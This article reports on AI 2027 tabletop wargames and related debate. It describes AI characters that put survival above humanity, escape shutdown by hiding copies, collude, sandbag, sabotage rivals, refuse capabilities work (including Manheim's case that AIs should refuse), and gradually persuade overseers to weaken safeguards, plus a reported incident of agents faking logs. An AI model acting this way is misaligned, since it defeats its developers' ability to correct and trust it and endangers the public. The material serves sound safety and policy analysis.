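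The AI might also keep a distorted version of these goals. Its specification might require it to act in the best interests of humanity, while nearly all its training consists of coding and research for its company. If it stops to reflect and concludes that humanity would be better off with slower progress, it loses time and scores worse, and any human who notices will probably treat the reflection as a bug. Over time, training favours an AI that believes its work is good for humanity. Kokotajlo compares this to people and institutions that keep their ideals but reinterpret them until they stop getting in the way.

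Another candidate is reward itself. An AI that wants anything else will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, so training will push it towards caring about the score. But people also learn from reward, and very few care about nothing else. Drug addicts perhaps come closest. A good safety team could also test for this by setting up situations in which the AI gets a high score for openly breaking the rules.

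An AI might also learn to pursue something that went along with reward in training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top right corner. Knowledge, resources and power help with almost any task, so an AI could similarly learn to pursue them for their own sake.

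The last category covers everything else. The AI might absorb ideas about how AIs behave from science fiction in its training data, develop its own moral theory through reasoning, or, if there is an objective morality, discover and follow it.

These goals can also combine. An AI might weigh several against each other all the time, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity. Or it might switch between them depending on the situation, like someone who thinks only about their career until they see a child drowning. Three of the scenario's authors estimated the chance that each possibility would feature prominently in a correct account of Agent-3's behaviour:

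| What drives the AI | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals as written | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, including power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| A mix that switches with the situation | 80% | 90% | 80% |
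| A mix that weighs goals against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

More than one answer can be right, so the columns don't add up to 100 percent. The first six rows add up to about two and a half for each of the three forecasters, which is the number of these goals each expects to matter. They agree that an AI's motives will probably be mixed, but they disagree about which goals will be included. Kokotajlo gives reward a 50 percent chance of being important, while Larsen gives it 5 percent. AI 2027 depicts one possibility, in which Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its specification and Agent-4's harsher training replaces most of that with drives such as gaining knowledge and power.

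Kokotajlo adds that an AI's goals may be stable only under familiar conditions. Two friends with nearly the same values can disagree strongly when a philosophy class asks them about runaway trolleys and utopias, and neither could have predicted their own answers. An AI might likewise act consistently in situations that resemble its training, then become unpredictable in new ones while remaining just as competent. A takeoff would constantly produce new situations, so even an AI whose goals had seemed clear for months might do something that nobody, including the AI, had expected.

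## Steven Adler's account of playing a misaligned AI, June 2025

The fullest published account by an AI player comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. He published it in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, on 24 June 2025, with the subtitle "Or: My afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence". The game lasted five hours and had 11 other players. Sharon Goldman interviewed him about it for *Fortune*.

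Adler knew the subject unusually well. He worked at OpenAI for four years, and he led teams including the one that tested models for dangerous capabilities, according to *Steven Adler*, a Roots of Progress profile in his own words. Fortune (2025) reported in January on his departure and his warning that the laboratories racing to build AGI were taking a risky gamble with humanity. The article also mentions Kokotajlo, who designed the exercise, as another former employee critical of the company. The AI Futures Project lists Adler among the people who commented on drafts of AI 2027.

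Adler already agreed with much of what the game assumes before he played. He shares the team's view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers want. His account is good evidence of what the role is like but weaker evidence that the scenario is right, since a player who doubted the scenario might have described the same game differently.

### A goal that puts survival first

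Under a rule set by dice roll, Adler's AI would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose between them.

The rule has no effect as long as nobody threatens such an AI. The AI can write good code, help cure diseases and answer questions honestly, and a company that tests it under these conditions will see much the same behaviour as from an AI with human values.

Taken literally, though, the rule puts no limit on how much the AI may harm people to survive. Suppose that cooperating leaves a 3 percent chance that the company will delete the AI, and that knocking out a country's power grid would cut this to 2 percent. An AI that always puts survival first would attack the grid. The chance of deletion is never exactly zero, so nearly every decision could count as a choice between survival and humanity. Few people would play the role this way. Most would probably read the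 instruction as "protect yourself when somebody seriously threatens you" and would have to decide for themselves what counts as serious.

The AI's job puts it at risk even if every human treats it well, because the job includes training stronger AIs. A company with a better model has little reason to keep running the old one, so if the AI is ordered to build a successor, obeying would make it obsolete. The AI can obey, stall, or try to build a successor that will protect it.

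An AI that wants something other than survival also has a reason to avoid being switched off. If its only aim is to cure cancer, for example, it can't do that after it is deleted. But it would have no reason to resist if a better model were going to finish the work, while Adler's AI still would. The other players could have told the two apart only by offering the AI a good replacement and watching what it did.

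Thirteen days before his account of the game, Adler published an article asking whether ChatGPT would risk a user's life to avoid being shut down, subtitled "It's dangerous if AI has a survival instinct". Thinking about this beforehand may have helped him play the part convincingly, but it also means the AI in the game behaved as one safety researcher expected a self-preserving AI to behave.

### Giving advice to people who might delete you

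Adler had to play an AI that was soon meant to be far smarter than he was. At the pace of AI 2027, a game of six rounds, each covering about three months, would have had him playing a superintelligence about half the time. He acknowledged that a real superintelligence would have made better plans.

Other characters asked the AI for advice, and each request gave Adler some influence over a decision. He only had to give answers useful enough that they would keep asking.

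An AI that wants to survive usually does best by giving honest, useful advice, since people are less likely to delete an adviser they rely on. Its interests differ from theirs on a few questions, such as whether to replace it, how much computing power to spend on testing it and whether to pause development. By the time somebody asks one of these questions, the AI may have given months of accurate advice on everything else.

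The players had more reason to be careful than real officials would, since they knew that dice had set the AI's values and that the values might be bad. They asked for its advice anyway, which is some evidence that people under pressure will consult a capable AI they don't fully trust. But asking has no real consequences in a game, and players naturally want to talk to the person with the most interesting role.

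Companies have also been careless about how their real systems advise people. In September 2025, on the AI and law podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot can give a president bad advice even if it has no hidden goal. Anthropic had published free tests for sycophancy in 2023, but OpenAI had not run them on its own models. Adler then ran some himself, which took about an hour and cost around 20 cents.

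A contributor to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a discussion of larger games, suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A crowd could think of more schemes than one person and talk to every character at once. But the organisers would have trouble keeping the AI's goal secret if hundreds of people knew it, and the crowd might not agree on a plan before the round ended.

More ideas would also give the facilitator more to judge. Another participant in the discussion, who had played in one of the AI Futures Project's games, wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, but it seemed limited by how much time the game master had for quick rulings. That player thought they had learned about as much from a similar game lasting an hour and a half as from the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours.

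### The Chinese government's AI

Adler was then surprised when another player arrived, acting as an AI held by the Chinese government. He later concluded that the struggle among AIs mattered more than he had expected.

China starts the game with a stolen model, so its AI was likely to matter, but that AI did not need its own player. At The Curve, a single AI player at each table could decide what the American and Chinese systems would do to each other. Adler instead had to deal with another player, who had their own plans and might refuse him.

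An AI that wants to survive may be in more danger from another AI than from any human in the game. The humans can shut it down, but they need its work and may not notice what it is doing. A rival AI can recognise its tricks, attack its computers or warn its owners. But the rival is also the only other character that might want to help it escape human control.

If China is running the stolen weights without much further training, the American and Chinese AIs are copies of one model. An AI that identifies with its weights might see the Chinese copy as a backup, because it would survive there even if the American company deleted it. An AI that cares only about its own running system would instead see a competitor of nearly equal ability. Two people will find it hard to act as copies of one mind, so casting a second player may itself encourage a struggle.

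Adler already knew from the worse ending of AI 2027 that rival AIs could matter. In May 2025 he had also argued in his newsletter that competition between the United States and China was harder than a race. Adler told Frazier that a race ends when somebody crosses the finish line, but the lead in AI has gone back and forth. Even a country that stayed behind could build an AI strong enough to attack the other's infrastructure. This gives each government an interest in containing the other's AI development, and he saw that as a reason for treaties with safeguards that both sides can verify.

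That argument is about two governments that each control an AI. In the game, the AIs had their own goals, so a treaty between the governments might not bind the AIs they relied on to carry it out.

One game can't show how often such a struggle would decide events, especially when the setup includes a second AI and the facilitator assigns it a player. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives the subject more attention and drops the quiet shutdown of Agent-4 that appears in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. The team now thinks it plausible that a misaligned AI of that ability would fight back. However, it already took that possibility seriously, and it organised Adler's game.

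It is also unclear whether rivalry between AIs would be good or bad for people. Each AI would have a reason to report the other's schemes, but it could also tell its own government that the other side was giving its AI more power and that holding back would be fatal. That second claim might well be true, which would make it hard to resist.

### Watching what AIs tell each other

Adler also concluded that people need to monitor the messages that AIs send each other. This mattered in the exercise because there was a second AI player, and two AIs that could talk privately could agree on something at the humans' expense. Players in a conference room can at least see two people whispering, but two real AIs might exchange thousands of messages without anybody noticing that they were in contact.

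The game covers only part of the problem. In AI 2027, most messages between AIs would pass among copies of one model inside OpenBrain. Adler played his AI's copies by himself, so they had no messages to intercept and couldn't disagree, misunderstand one another or report a misbehaving copy.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is better evidence on this point. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar describes roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinating through an improvised message board on OpenAI's infrastructure. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs, and none of the agents alerted a human.

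OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company allowed the evaluations to continue. So a company can collect the right warnings and still fail to act on them. It also needs someone with the authority to stop the agents, and records that the agents can't edit.

In April 2025, before he published his account of the game, Adler pointed out that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on, and argued that the companies should monitor this use for signs of deception. The game added a second AI that such a model might conspire with.

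### The AI as an insider

His broadest recommendation was to treat AIs somewhat as organisations treat insiders who may do harm. An insider has authorised access, so firewalls and locked doors do little to stop them. For example, an employee whose job requires reading secret files can also copy them.

From the start, the company wanted the work of Adler's AI and other characters wanted its advice, so it could gain influence without breaking into anything. But the organisers had given it this position, and the dice had determined that it would be disloyal when its survival was at stake. The game illustrates why a company might want precautions against such an AI, but doesn't show whether they would have stopped it.

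The way companies use new models is a better argument for these exercises. Adler told Frazier that the riskiest moment may come before a model's release, when the company's researchers first use it to write code. That code may include the security software meant to contain the model. A model that has copied itself elsewhere will survive even if the company turns off its data centre.

Adler compared this to a carmaker driving a new car around its own lot, though an accident there mostly hurts employees, while an escaped AI could harm people everywhere. He also warned that requiring tests only before release could increase the danger, because a company might delay both the tests and the release while it kept using the model internally.

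By June 2026, others were applying the idea to governments. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model deployed inside a government agency can pose functionally the same risk as human personnel, and that existing policies and detection programmes have not yet adapted. The definition of insider risk it uses includes people who do harm unwittingly. This could fit an AI too. Adler told Frazier that bad data on the internet can give a model a hidden objective that persists through safety training.

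An organisation can easily apply some ordinary precautions to an AI, such as giving it only the access a task requires and recording what it does. Requiring a second person to approve dangerous actions works less well if another copy of the same model fills that role, which in Adler's game would have meant Adler approving his own request.

Threats of punishment may even backfire. A human employee who steals secrets risks prison, and the nearest equivalent for Adler's AI is deletion. Since that AI values its survival above everything else, the threat gives it a strong reason to behave while anybody is watching, but also to hide any mistake it has already made.

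AI companies can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it access to anything important, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But it is hard to know whether these tests would reveal a hidden goal. Adler praised an Anthropic experiment on this problem, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and then tested whether it could be discovered. An exercise could borrow this method by asking the human players, before the debriefing, to write down what goal they think the AI has.

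### Whether the timeline matters

Goldman raised the concern that AI 2027's timeline is too aggressive. Adler treats this pace as an assumption in his own account. The exercise explores what happens if AI develops that quickly, and he hopes it will help people handle rapid development "if it does happen".

Frazier raised a similar objection to Adler in September 2025, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5, the world looked much as it had in 2022, and people who warned of extinction seemed to have raised a false alarm. Adler replied that nobody had expected GPT-5 to cause extinction. Safety researchers thought such a danger was still some years away and disagreed about how many.

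He also thought that recent models were already causing serious harm. Anthropic had reported that criminals were using its AI, Claude, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI had both found that their latest models, without safeguards, could help an ordinary student with some scientific training do much more harm with biological or chemical weapons. The lack of a catastrophe might therefore be partly due to safeguards that other developers wouldn't bother with.

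This is a reasonable defence of worrying about AI, but it doesn't show that the game runs at the right speed. The case for treating AIs as possible insiders depends least on speed, because it applies whenever a company gives an AI access to something valuable. The players' reliance on the AI's advice depends more on speed. If each round had represented two years, they would have had time to check the advice and train people who could do without it.

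A slower takeoff could make the struggle among AIs more important. When AI research runs at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and the AI in second place may pose little threat to the leader. At normal speed, the same lead equals only six months of progress, so more companies and countries would have AIs of similar ability, and a game would need more than two AI players to represent them.

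The organisers have since moved the start of the scenario from April 2027 to January 2028, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a later session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. By then, a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee, matching the company's best engineers at coding and human experts in a growing range of other work. Each turn still covers only one to three months, so the AI player's character has to improve very quickly.

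## Refusals, a misread AI and a late shutdown, reported by spring 2026

Adler's AI had a reason not to build a better model, because it wanted to survive. In several other games, AI players held back for reasons mostly unrelated to survival, and the other players did not always understand why.

Most of these stories come from the comments on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay by David Manheim on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Manheim argued that AI systems should decline to do capabilities research, which is work that makes AI more powerful, as opposed to safer. People who had run or attended tabletop exercises replied that they had seen something like this happen. Each described it in a few sentences.

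### Misaligned AIs that held back

One reply came from someone who wrote of "our tabletop exercises" and was evidently an organiser. In one of those exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to start a runaway cycle of self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences it would produce. The organiser did not say whether one person played all the AIs, what the humans did with the time this gave them, or how the game ended.

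In AI 2027, Agent-4 is in the same position but successfully builds Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 could give its successor whatever goals it chose, which OpenBrain had failed to do with Agent-4. The AI players in this game expected to fail at this, just as the humans had.

Manheim's essay gives their reasoning at greater length, and he wrote it largely for near-future AI systems, in case they listen to reason when humans won't. He expects companies to try to make each generation of models serve the companies' goals, and mostly fail. The next model's goals are unlikely to match those of the model that helped build it, so a misaligned AI that does this work helps to create a stronger AI with different goals. Manheim thinks "self-improvement" is the wrong term for this, because each model is building its own replacement.

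An AI might not mind being replaced, and might even welcome a future in which AIs have taken over from humans. Manheim answers that when humans lose control, no particular AI necessarily gains it. AIs could keep multiplying and competing until each has barely enough to keep running, which he thinks would be almost as bad for them as for people. He accepts that this argument would not persuade an AI that wants faster progress for its own sake.

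A rough calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the AI's choice. Suppose it gets 100 points if it builds a superintelligent successor that shares its goals, 50 if nobody builds superintelligence, and nothing if the successor has other goals or a rival gets there first. If it has a 20 percent chance of passing on its goals, building is worth 20 points on average. Refusing is worth 50 if everyone else refuses too, but only 20 if there is a 60 percent chance that a rival goes ahead. If that chance is higher, the AI should build.

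### Rivals, and a slightly smarter AI

The commenters' two main objections each change one of those numbers. One commenter pointed out that the AIs would be in the same race as the humans. An AI that refuses to build its successor may expect another company's AI to do so anyway. Companies also favour models that get research done, which puts pressure on an AI to hold convenient beliefs, such as that its current methods will probably align its successor. Its estimate could then rise from 20 to 60 percent without its real chances improving.

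Another commenter thought the AIs would be in a better position than people. Humans race partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real. If it is real, AIs that think more clearly will become more certain of it and better at coordinating, while human abilities stay the same. This is plausible, but it requires AIs to reach that certainty before they have done most of the dangerous work.

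The game is weak evidence on this point because every AI refused, so none lost anything to a rival. Two AI players in a conference room can reach an understanding in a minute, then check that it holds by listening to each other's announcements. AIs at competing companies may be unable to talk, and even if they can, neither can easily check what the other is doing in its own data centre.

The second objection was that refusal makes sense only if alignment is close to impossible. If the problem is just beyond humans, a machine slightly smarter than us might solve it. In the calculation above, doubling the chance of success to 40 percent means the AI should build as soon as it thinks a rival is more than 20 percent likely to go ahead. One reply was that if such a machine solved alignment when its company had told it to work on capabilities, the argument for refusing would evidently have succeeded.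 That reply is fair if the AI shares its solution with people. But a misaligned AI that learns to align its successors can align them with itself, as Agent-4 does, so misaligned AIs are most likely to hold back when the problem is too hard for them as well.

One commenter disputed Manheim's claim that a model can only build its replacement, arguing that the first AI as good at research as a top human might find ways to become more capable while keeping its character, for example by designing its own further training. Unlike a person, it could study and change its own program and the process that produced it. The methods that created it would also be among the best available, so they would tend to produce AIs like it. Improving carefully would be slower than racing, but the commenter guessed that a lead of a few months could be enough to stay ahead. If so, an AI player would not have to choose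 between refusing and losing its goals. The commenter still agreed with Manheim that AIs should refuse.

How the company responds to a refusal matters just as much. Manheim concedes that companies can punish a model for refusing, or keep trying until they get one that complies. One commenter asked whether companies could just train the refusals out. The reply was that this would be harder than it sounds, because an AI that can tell training from real use may learn to comply only in training. AI control is a field that develops safeguards for using an AI that might be working against its developers, and another commenter worried that an irresponsible company could use those safeguards to force a reluctant AI to do its best at capabilities research. In a tabletop exercise, the company can announce that it is retraining its model, but unless the facilitator changes the AI's goal, the same person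 will still be playing the AI with the same objections.

Another commenter considered an AI that, much like Adler's, only wants to be alive in the distant future. It could try to stop its replacement, but to be safe it would also have to permanently stop all research that might produce a misaligned superintelligence and every human attempt to shut it down, which comes close to taking over the world. It could instead accept deletion and try to leave behind somebody who would want to revive it. Humans are sentimental and sometimes honour their debts, so they might be more likely to revive it than a superintelligence with no reason to keep its side of a bargain. The AI would secretly pass the plan from model to model until one was strong enough to halt AI research but still too weak to take over, since a model that could take over would no longer need the plan. An AI player could attempt this,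 though the reward would come long after the game ended.

### An aligned AI that admitted to sandbagging

Another commenter asked whether anybody had collected stories from these exercises, because the few they had heard were "extremely interesting and very funny". They gave a second-hand example in which the Western side's AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever the Western powers tried to get it to show what it could do, it declared that it was sandbagging. The others were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that they had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

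The players' suspicion is understandable. In AI 2027, sandbagging on safety research is one of the signs that gives Agent-4 away, and anyone who knew the story would have been looking for it. But Agent-4 hides its sandbagging because OpenBrain might shut it down if it found out. An AI that announces its sandbagging every turn gives up the main advantage of doing it. The announcement should probably have made the players less worried that the AI was plotting against them and more worried that they couldn't make it do anything.

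That second worry would have been reasonable even if they had known its goals. The AI had decided by itself how fast the transition should go and had not explained why to the people it was meant to help. If its judgment had been poor, they could not have corrected it. AI safety researchers often distinguish an AI that wants good things for people from one that lets people direct and correct it, and this AI was only the first kind.

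The AI player was also partly responsible for the misunderstanding. An aligned AI that wanted a smooth transition could have told the president which abilities it was holding back and what would have to change before it used them. The other players might not have believed this, since a hostile AI could say the same, but they would have had something to bargain over. The person who passed on the story didn't say whether anyone asked the AI about this.

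### An AI with conditions

In the next game, the AI player did state terms. A participant who had faced the AI wrote that after the Trump administration took over the American company, the American AI refused to do more capabilities work until people it trusted were in charge. The race with China was still going on, and the AI was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

The American AI's offer of sabotage addresses the objection that rivals will go ahead anyway. If the AI had only stopped working, China would have caught up, and the government would have had more reason each turn to replace it with a more obedient model. By slowing China down, the AI could continue its strike with less harm to its own side. An AI that refuses because it fears what comes next might sabotage every rival it can reach, and those rivals would see this as an attack.

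Another comment in the same exchange describes a "spec-aligned" AI, one that had the goals in its model specification, such as human flourishing. The AI did not trust that the company's leadership, which in this game meant Trump, shared those goals. The two comments almost certainly describe the same game, because in both Trump controls the company and the AI objects to the people in charge. They may also come from the same person.

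The game with the sandbagging AI was probably a different one. It also had a well-meaning Western AI that withheld its work, but nobody knew what that AI wanted until the end, whereas the AI in this game made demands during play. The participant who described the demands was unsure whether the two examples were different, and a reply suggested that they were. The game in which every AI was misaligned can't be either of these. So the comments cover three games, or just possibly two if the sandbagging story changed as people retold it.

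According to the comment about Trump, the exercise also wasn't realistic, because it started the AI with an optimistic mix of values. Besides following its specification, the AI tended towards "myopic reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to get a high score, without planning beyond that task. Such an AI might fake a test result to finish a job, but this habit gives it no reason to scheme for months. Three AI 2027 authors gave odds that the goals as written in the specification would be prominent in an AI like Agent-3, and none put the odds above 50%.

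Even with these values, the AI ended up trying to choose who ran the company. A specification may not cover a government seizing the company, so the AI player has to decide whether the new leaders inherit the old ones' authority. An AI that decides they do will work for whoever takes over, while one that decides they don't is judging who may govern it, which people on the losing side will find hard to distinguish from a bid for power. People would disagree about whether the AI in this game was aligned, even though they would agree on everything it did.

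### Players who weren't sure what the AI was

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, written by a game designer who took part, describes a test in Berkeley of D. Scott Phoenix's game The Endgame. About 40 people played three rounds in teams, with three players each for the US government, OpenAI, investors and the public, among others. Three people also played "The AI", and some players couldn't tell whether this team was an independent superintelligence or human criminals using powerful models whose safeguards they had disabled.

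Who is behind the attack affects what the other teams should do. Police can arrest criminals, and the company can repair the safeguards, but neither helps much if the model itself is the attacker. Real officials could easily face the same uncertainty in the first days of an attack. In this game, it came from unclear rules, and the designer wanted to remove it in a new version by giving the criminal plot to the players representing the public.

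The designer also suggested that the AI players begin as near-spectators and gain powers, such as cyberattacks and control of money or military units, as companies release better models. Only the AI team would know what it could currently do. By the late stages it would be virtually unstoppable unless the whole world put everything else aside to fight it. This would show how suddenly a threat might appear, but it would leave out much of what happened in the games above, because an AI that only watches the early rounds has no work to refuse and nobody depends on it.

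### The shutdown in Washington

A participant who played on the human side of an exercise in Washington, D.C., based on AI 2027, wrote about it roughly a year later. The room was full of well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI player went rogue so obviously that the humans got the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They responded by shutting down AI around the world and unplugging the servers, but this took a few months, and by the time they finished, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers somewhere.

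The game ended there, after a slow shutdown and an escape. The players largely agreed that the rogue superintelligence would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find some way to expand its power, whether by manipulating people, by hacking or by something they would never think of. The participant summed up the result as "We lost," but the defeat was the players' forecast and was not played out.

The shutdown may have been slow partly because of the format. When each turn covers a few months, even an urgent order may not take full effect until the next turn. Still, governments would need time to agree, find every data centre and make sure that nobody had kept one running. A much faster shutdown might also have failed, since an AI with inside access could presumably copy its weights as quickly as the Chinese spies in AI 2027 do. The most important question is whether the AI copied itself out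 before anybody was alarmed, but the participant didn't say when or how it escaped, or whether the facilitator rolled dice for it.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecast of defeat. Agent-4 is formidable partly because it runs as a huge number of fast copies. An AI on a few computers could run far fewer, and with the world's servers unplugged it would have few places to spread to and no practical way to train a stronger successor. Governments would also have time to look for it. But the AI could wait too, since people would eventually want their computers back and some government might restart AI development in secret. The AI could encourage a secret restart by setting countries against each other, which would take little computing power. Another hour of play would have tested whether the governments stayed united, but it could hardly have tested how well a superintelligence can hide.

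The participant thought the humans had made a different mistake by also unplugging every AI that might have helped them fight the rogue one. They had behaved as if they had unlimited time to build new systems they understood and could control. But it's unclear whether the other AIs would have helped. To compete with a superintelligence, they might have had to act at superhuman speed with little supervision, because machines that only follow simple orders could lose. The humans would then have been handing power to some AIs to stop another. If those AIs came from the same company as the rogue one, they might have had the same faults.

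Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more hopeful view that he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that if people solve alignment, AIs working for humans can use any strategy a rogue AI could use to gain influence, so the side that starts with more resources should keep its advantage. The participant objected that this seems to assume aligned AIs can build stronger systems without worrying that those systems will go rogue. The same worry led the misaligned AIs in the organiser's game to hold back. An aligned AI in a war would have less freedom to stop building stronger systems, since its enemy might continue.

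People also disagree about whether a real AI would give such an obvious warning. One of Manheim's commenters suggested that the first AI to attempt a takeover will tend to be the one that most overestimates its chances, so early attempts will probably fail. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overvalued the item. The reply was that companies will be trying to prevent such attempts, and the better they are at it, the later the first one gets through. By then the AI may be strong enough to win. A cautious AI would also choose to wait until it was less likely to fail or be caught.

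The AI in Washington falls between these two cases, because it acted early enough for the world to notice and shut it down, but late enough to leave a copy behind. The participant thought that people now worry mostly about every copy of a model turning on its developers at once, after a long period of secret planning. They considered it almost certain that, unless something changed, some individual copy of a superintelligent AI would eventually go rogue, because of a bad instruction, a misunderstanding or no obvious cause. They were also troubled by researchers who seem content if an AI misbehaves only about 1 percent of the time. If 1 percent of Agent-4's 300,000 copies went rogue, that would be 3,000 rogue copies.

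## Games with a cautious government and several AIs, reported by summer 2026

In the Washington game, the humans agreed to shut AI down only after it had openly gone rogue. In two other games, one government wanted to stop earlier. Thomas Kwa, a researcher who worked at METR before joining OpenAI, played in both. The humans won easily when the cautious government was American, but the AIs won easily when it was Chinese.

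Both games took place before the AI Futures Project published a long scenario about a US-led pause in summer 2026. Kwa wrote his reflections on the day of the Chinese-led game, probably while he was still at METR. He had played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who was there, so he did not reveal his own role. Several people, including at least one organiser, replied and argued about how many AIs such a game should contain.

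### When Washington wants to stop

The premise of the American-led game resembled what the AI Futures Project calls Plan A. The US administration was more competent and much more afraid of an AI catastrophe than Kwa expects a real administration to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. Kwa says the humans won because the pause held.

He also says China signed because almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future was better for it than no agreement. Without a deal, China would probably lose the race to the United States, and both countries would face some risk that the American AIs would take over. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

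The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) turns the same idea into a story. The American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, calls a joint regulatory regime for AI the linchpin of the plan.

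Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), reports that the scenario's writers each give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs.

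Kwa's American-led game is also open to Friedman's objection, since the cautious administration was already in office when play began. The game also covered too little time to test whether a pause can last for years. It did test whether a self-interested China would accept an American offer, and the objection doesn't apply to that part.

### When Beijing wants to stop

In the other game, which the players called "Optimal China", China's leaders were the competent and worried ones. They considered both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The players for the AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted as they expected their real counterparts to.

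China could not get a pause. It had less computing power and less influence over other countries than the United States. Kwa thinks that even if China had been ahead on safety and had put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would still have been in a difficult position. The American government and the leading company didn't care about the risk of an AI takeover, and China had nothing else to offer them.

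In a calculation with invented numbers, whether the United States accepts a pause depends on how likely it thinks an AI takeover is. Suppose each government cares only about its share of the future, and the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning the race. If Washington ignores the risk of takeover, it expects 80 percent of the future from racing and 50 percent from an equal split under a pause, so it refuses the pause. If it thinks half of all races end with AIs in charge, it expects only 40 percent from racing and accepts the same offer. China has a 20 percent chance of winning, so it would accept even a quarter of the future whether or not it worried about takeover. China's own opinion about the danger therefore hardly changes the result. To persuade Washington to accept an equal split, China would have to change Washington's opinion of the danger or make racing less attractive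 to the Americans.

Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. An organiser also replied to Kwa that China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. The organiser wanted to replay the scenario to see whether China could win. Kwa noted that China had little time, because the scenario starts about nine months before superintelligence. If each turn covers three months, China has three turns to win over foreign governments, build up computing power and negotiate. A Chinese government that had worried about AI for several years beforehand might have had much more to bargain with.

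### Missiles and the value of Taiwan

At one point in Optimal China, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and, with them, much of the world's computing power. Kwa doesn't say who fired them. Taiwan, the largest source of new computing power, became even more important because a month of its production was now a larger share of the total.

For example, suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan's factories add 3 a month. Anyone who seizes the island gains 3 percent of the world's total each month, which matters little if superintelligence is nine months away. If missiles then destroy 70 units, the same factories add 10 percent a month, and whoever controls them could outgrow everyone else before superintelligence arrives.

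Kwa pointed out that this could happen without any missiles. If someone invented a far more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, the old chips would lose much of their value and the supply of new ones would matter most. One reader agreed about Taiwan and also argued that an invasion is rather likely and that forecasts don't account for it enough. The reader made an exception for the very fastest takeoffs, presumably because new chips would then arrive too late to matter.

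### An AI that the safety tests missed

In Optimal China, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a set of possibilities that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The result was a mixture in which the AI strongly wanted power, had some ethical limits on how it would get it, and wanted to some extent to follow its model specification.

The American companies tested the AI but did not discover that it was misaligned. Their tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI's ethical limits ruled out. A company might check, for instance, whether a model will blackmail an engineer or falsify a log, and this AI could pass every test of that kind without pretending. The AI in Kwa's game could behave the same way whether or not anybody was watching, whereas Agent-4 in AI 2027 has to underperform on purpose to hide its goals, which gives investigators something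 to find.

Kwa thinks the problem extends beyond the game. As far as he knew, nobody had good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic environments for them are hard to build, and he didn't know what to do about this. A test for blackmail needs only one staged situation and one clearly forbidden act, but a test for gradual influence would have to cover many conversations with people who have real decisions to make, and any single piece of advice might be defensible.

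The AI's mixed goals also make the result hard to label. Voters often elect politicians who want influence and have scruples, but elections, rivals and old age limit those politicians' power. An AI that became the main adviser to several governments in a few months might face no such limits, even if it never broke a rule to get there.

### Persuading the people who write the rules

Kwa's main lesson was that AIs can effectively take over early in the game, when they are very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Once AIs are capable enough, everyone with strategic importance needs AI advisers to avoid falling behind. The AIs can then use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

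This can happen even if the AI obeys its specification and is "corrigible", meaning it lets people correct it. Corrigibility is supposed to be a safeguard because people can change an AI that turns out to have bad goals. In the game, people under the AI's influence rewrote the specification to reflect the AI's values. The company would then train the AI to follow the new text, which would give it more freedom to pursue the goals it already had.

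Suppose a specification requires human approval for every change to a company's security systems. The AI truthfully points out that approvals take days and that a rival government attacks every night, so the chief executive drops the requirement. Some months later, the AI recommends an exemption for emergencies in another area, again with good reasons. At each step, the AI has obeyed the current rules, and someone with the authority to change them has done so. An outside reviewer might notice the pattern, but if everyone important relies on AI advisers, the reviewer probably relies on them too.

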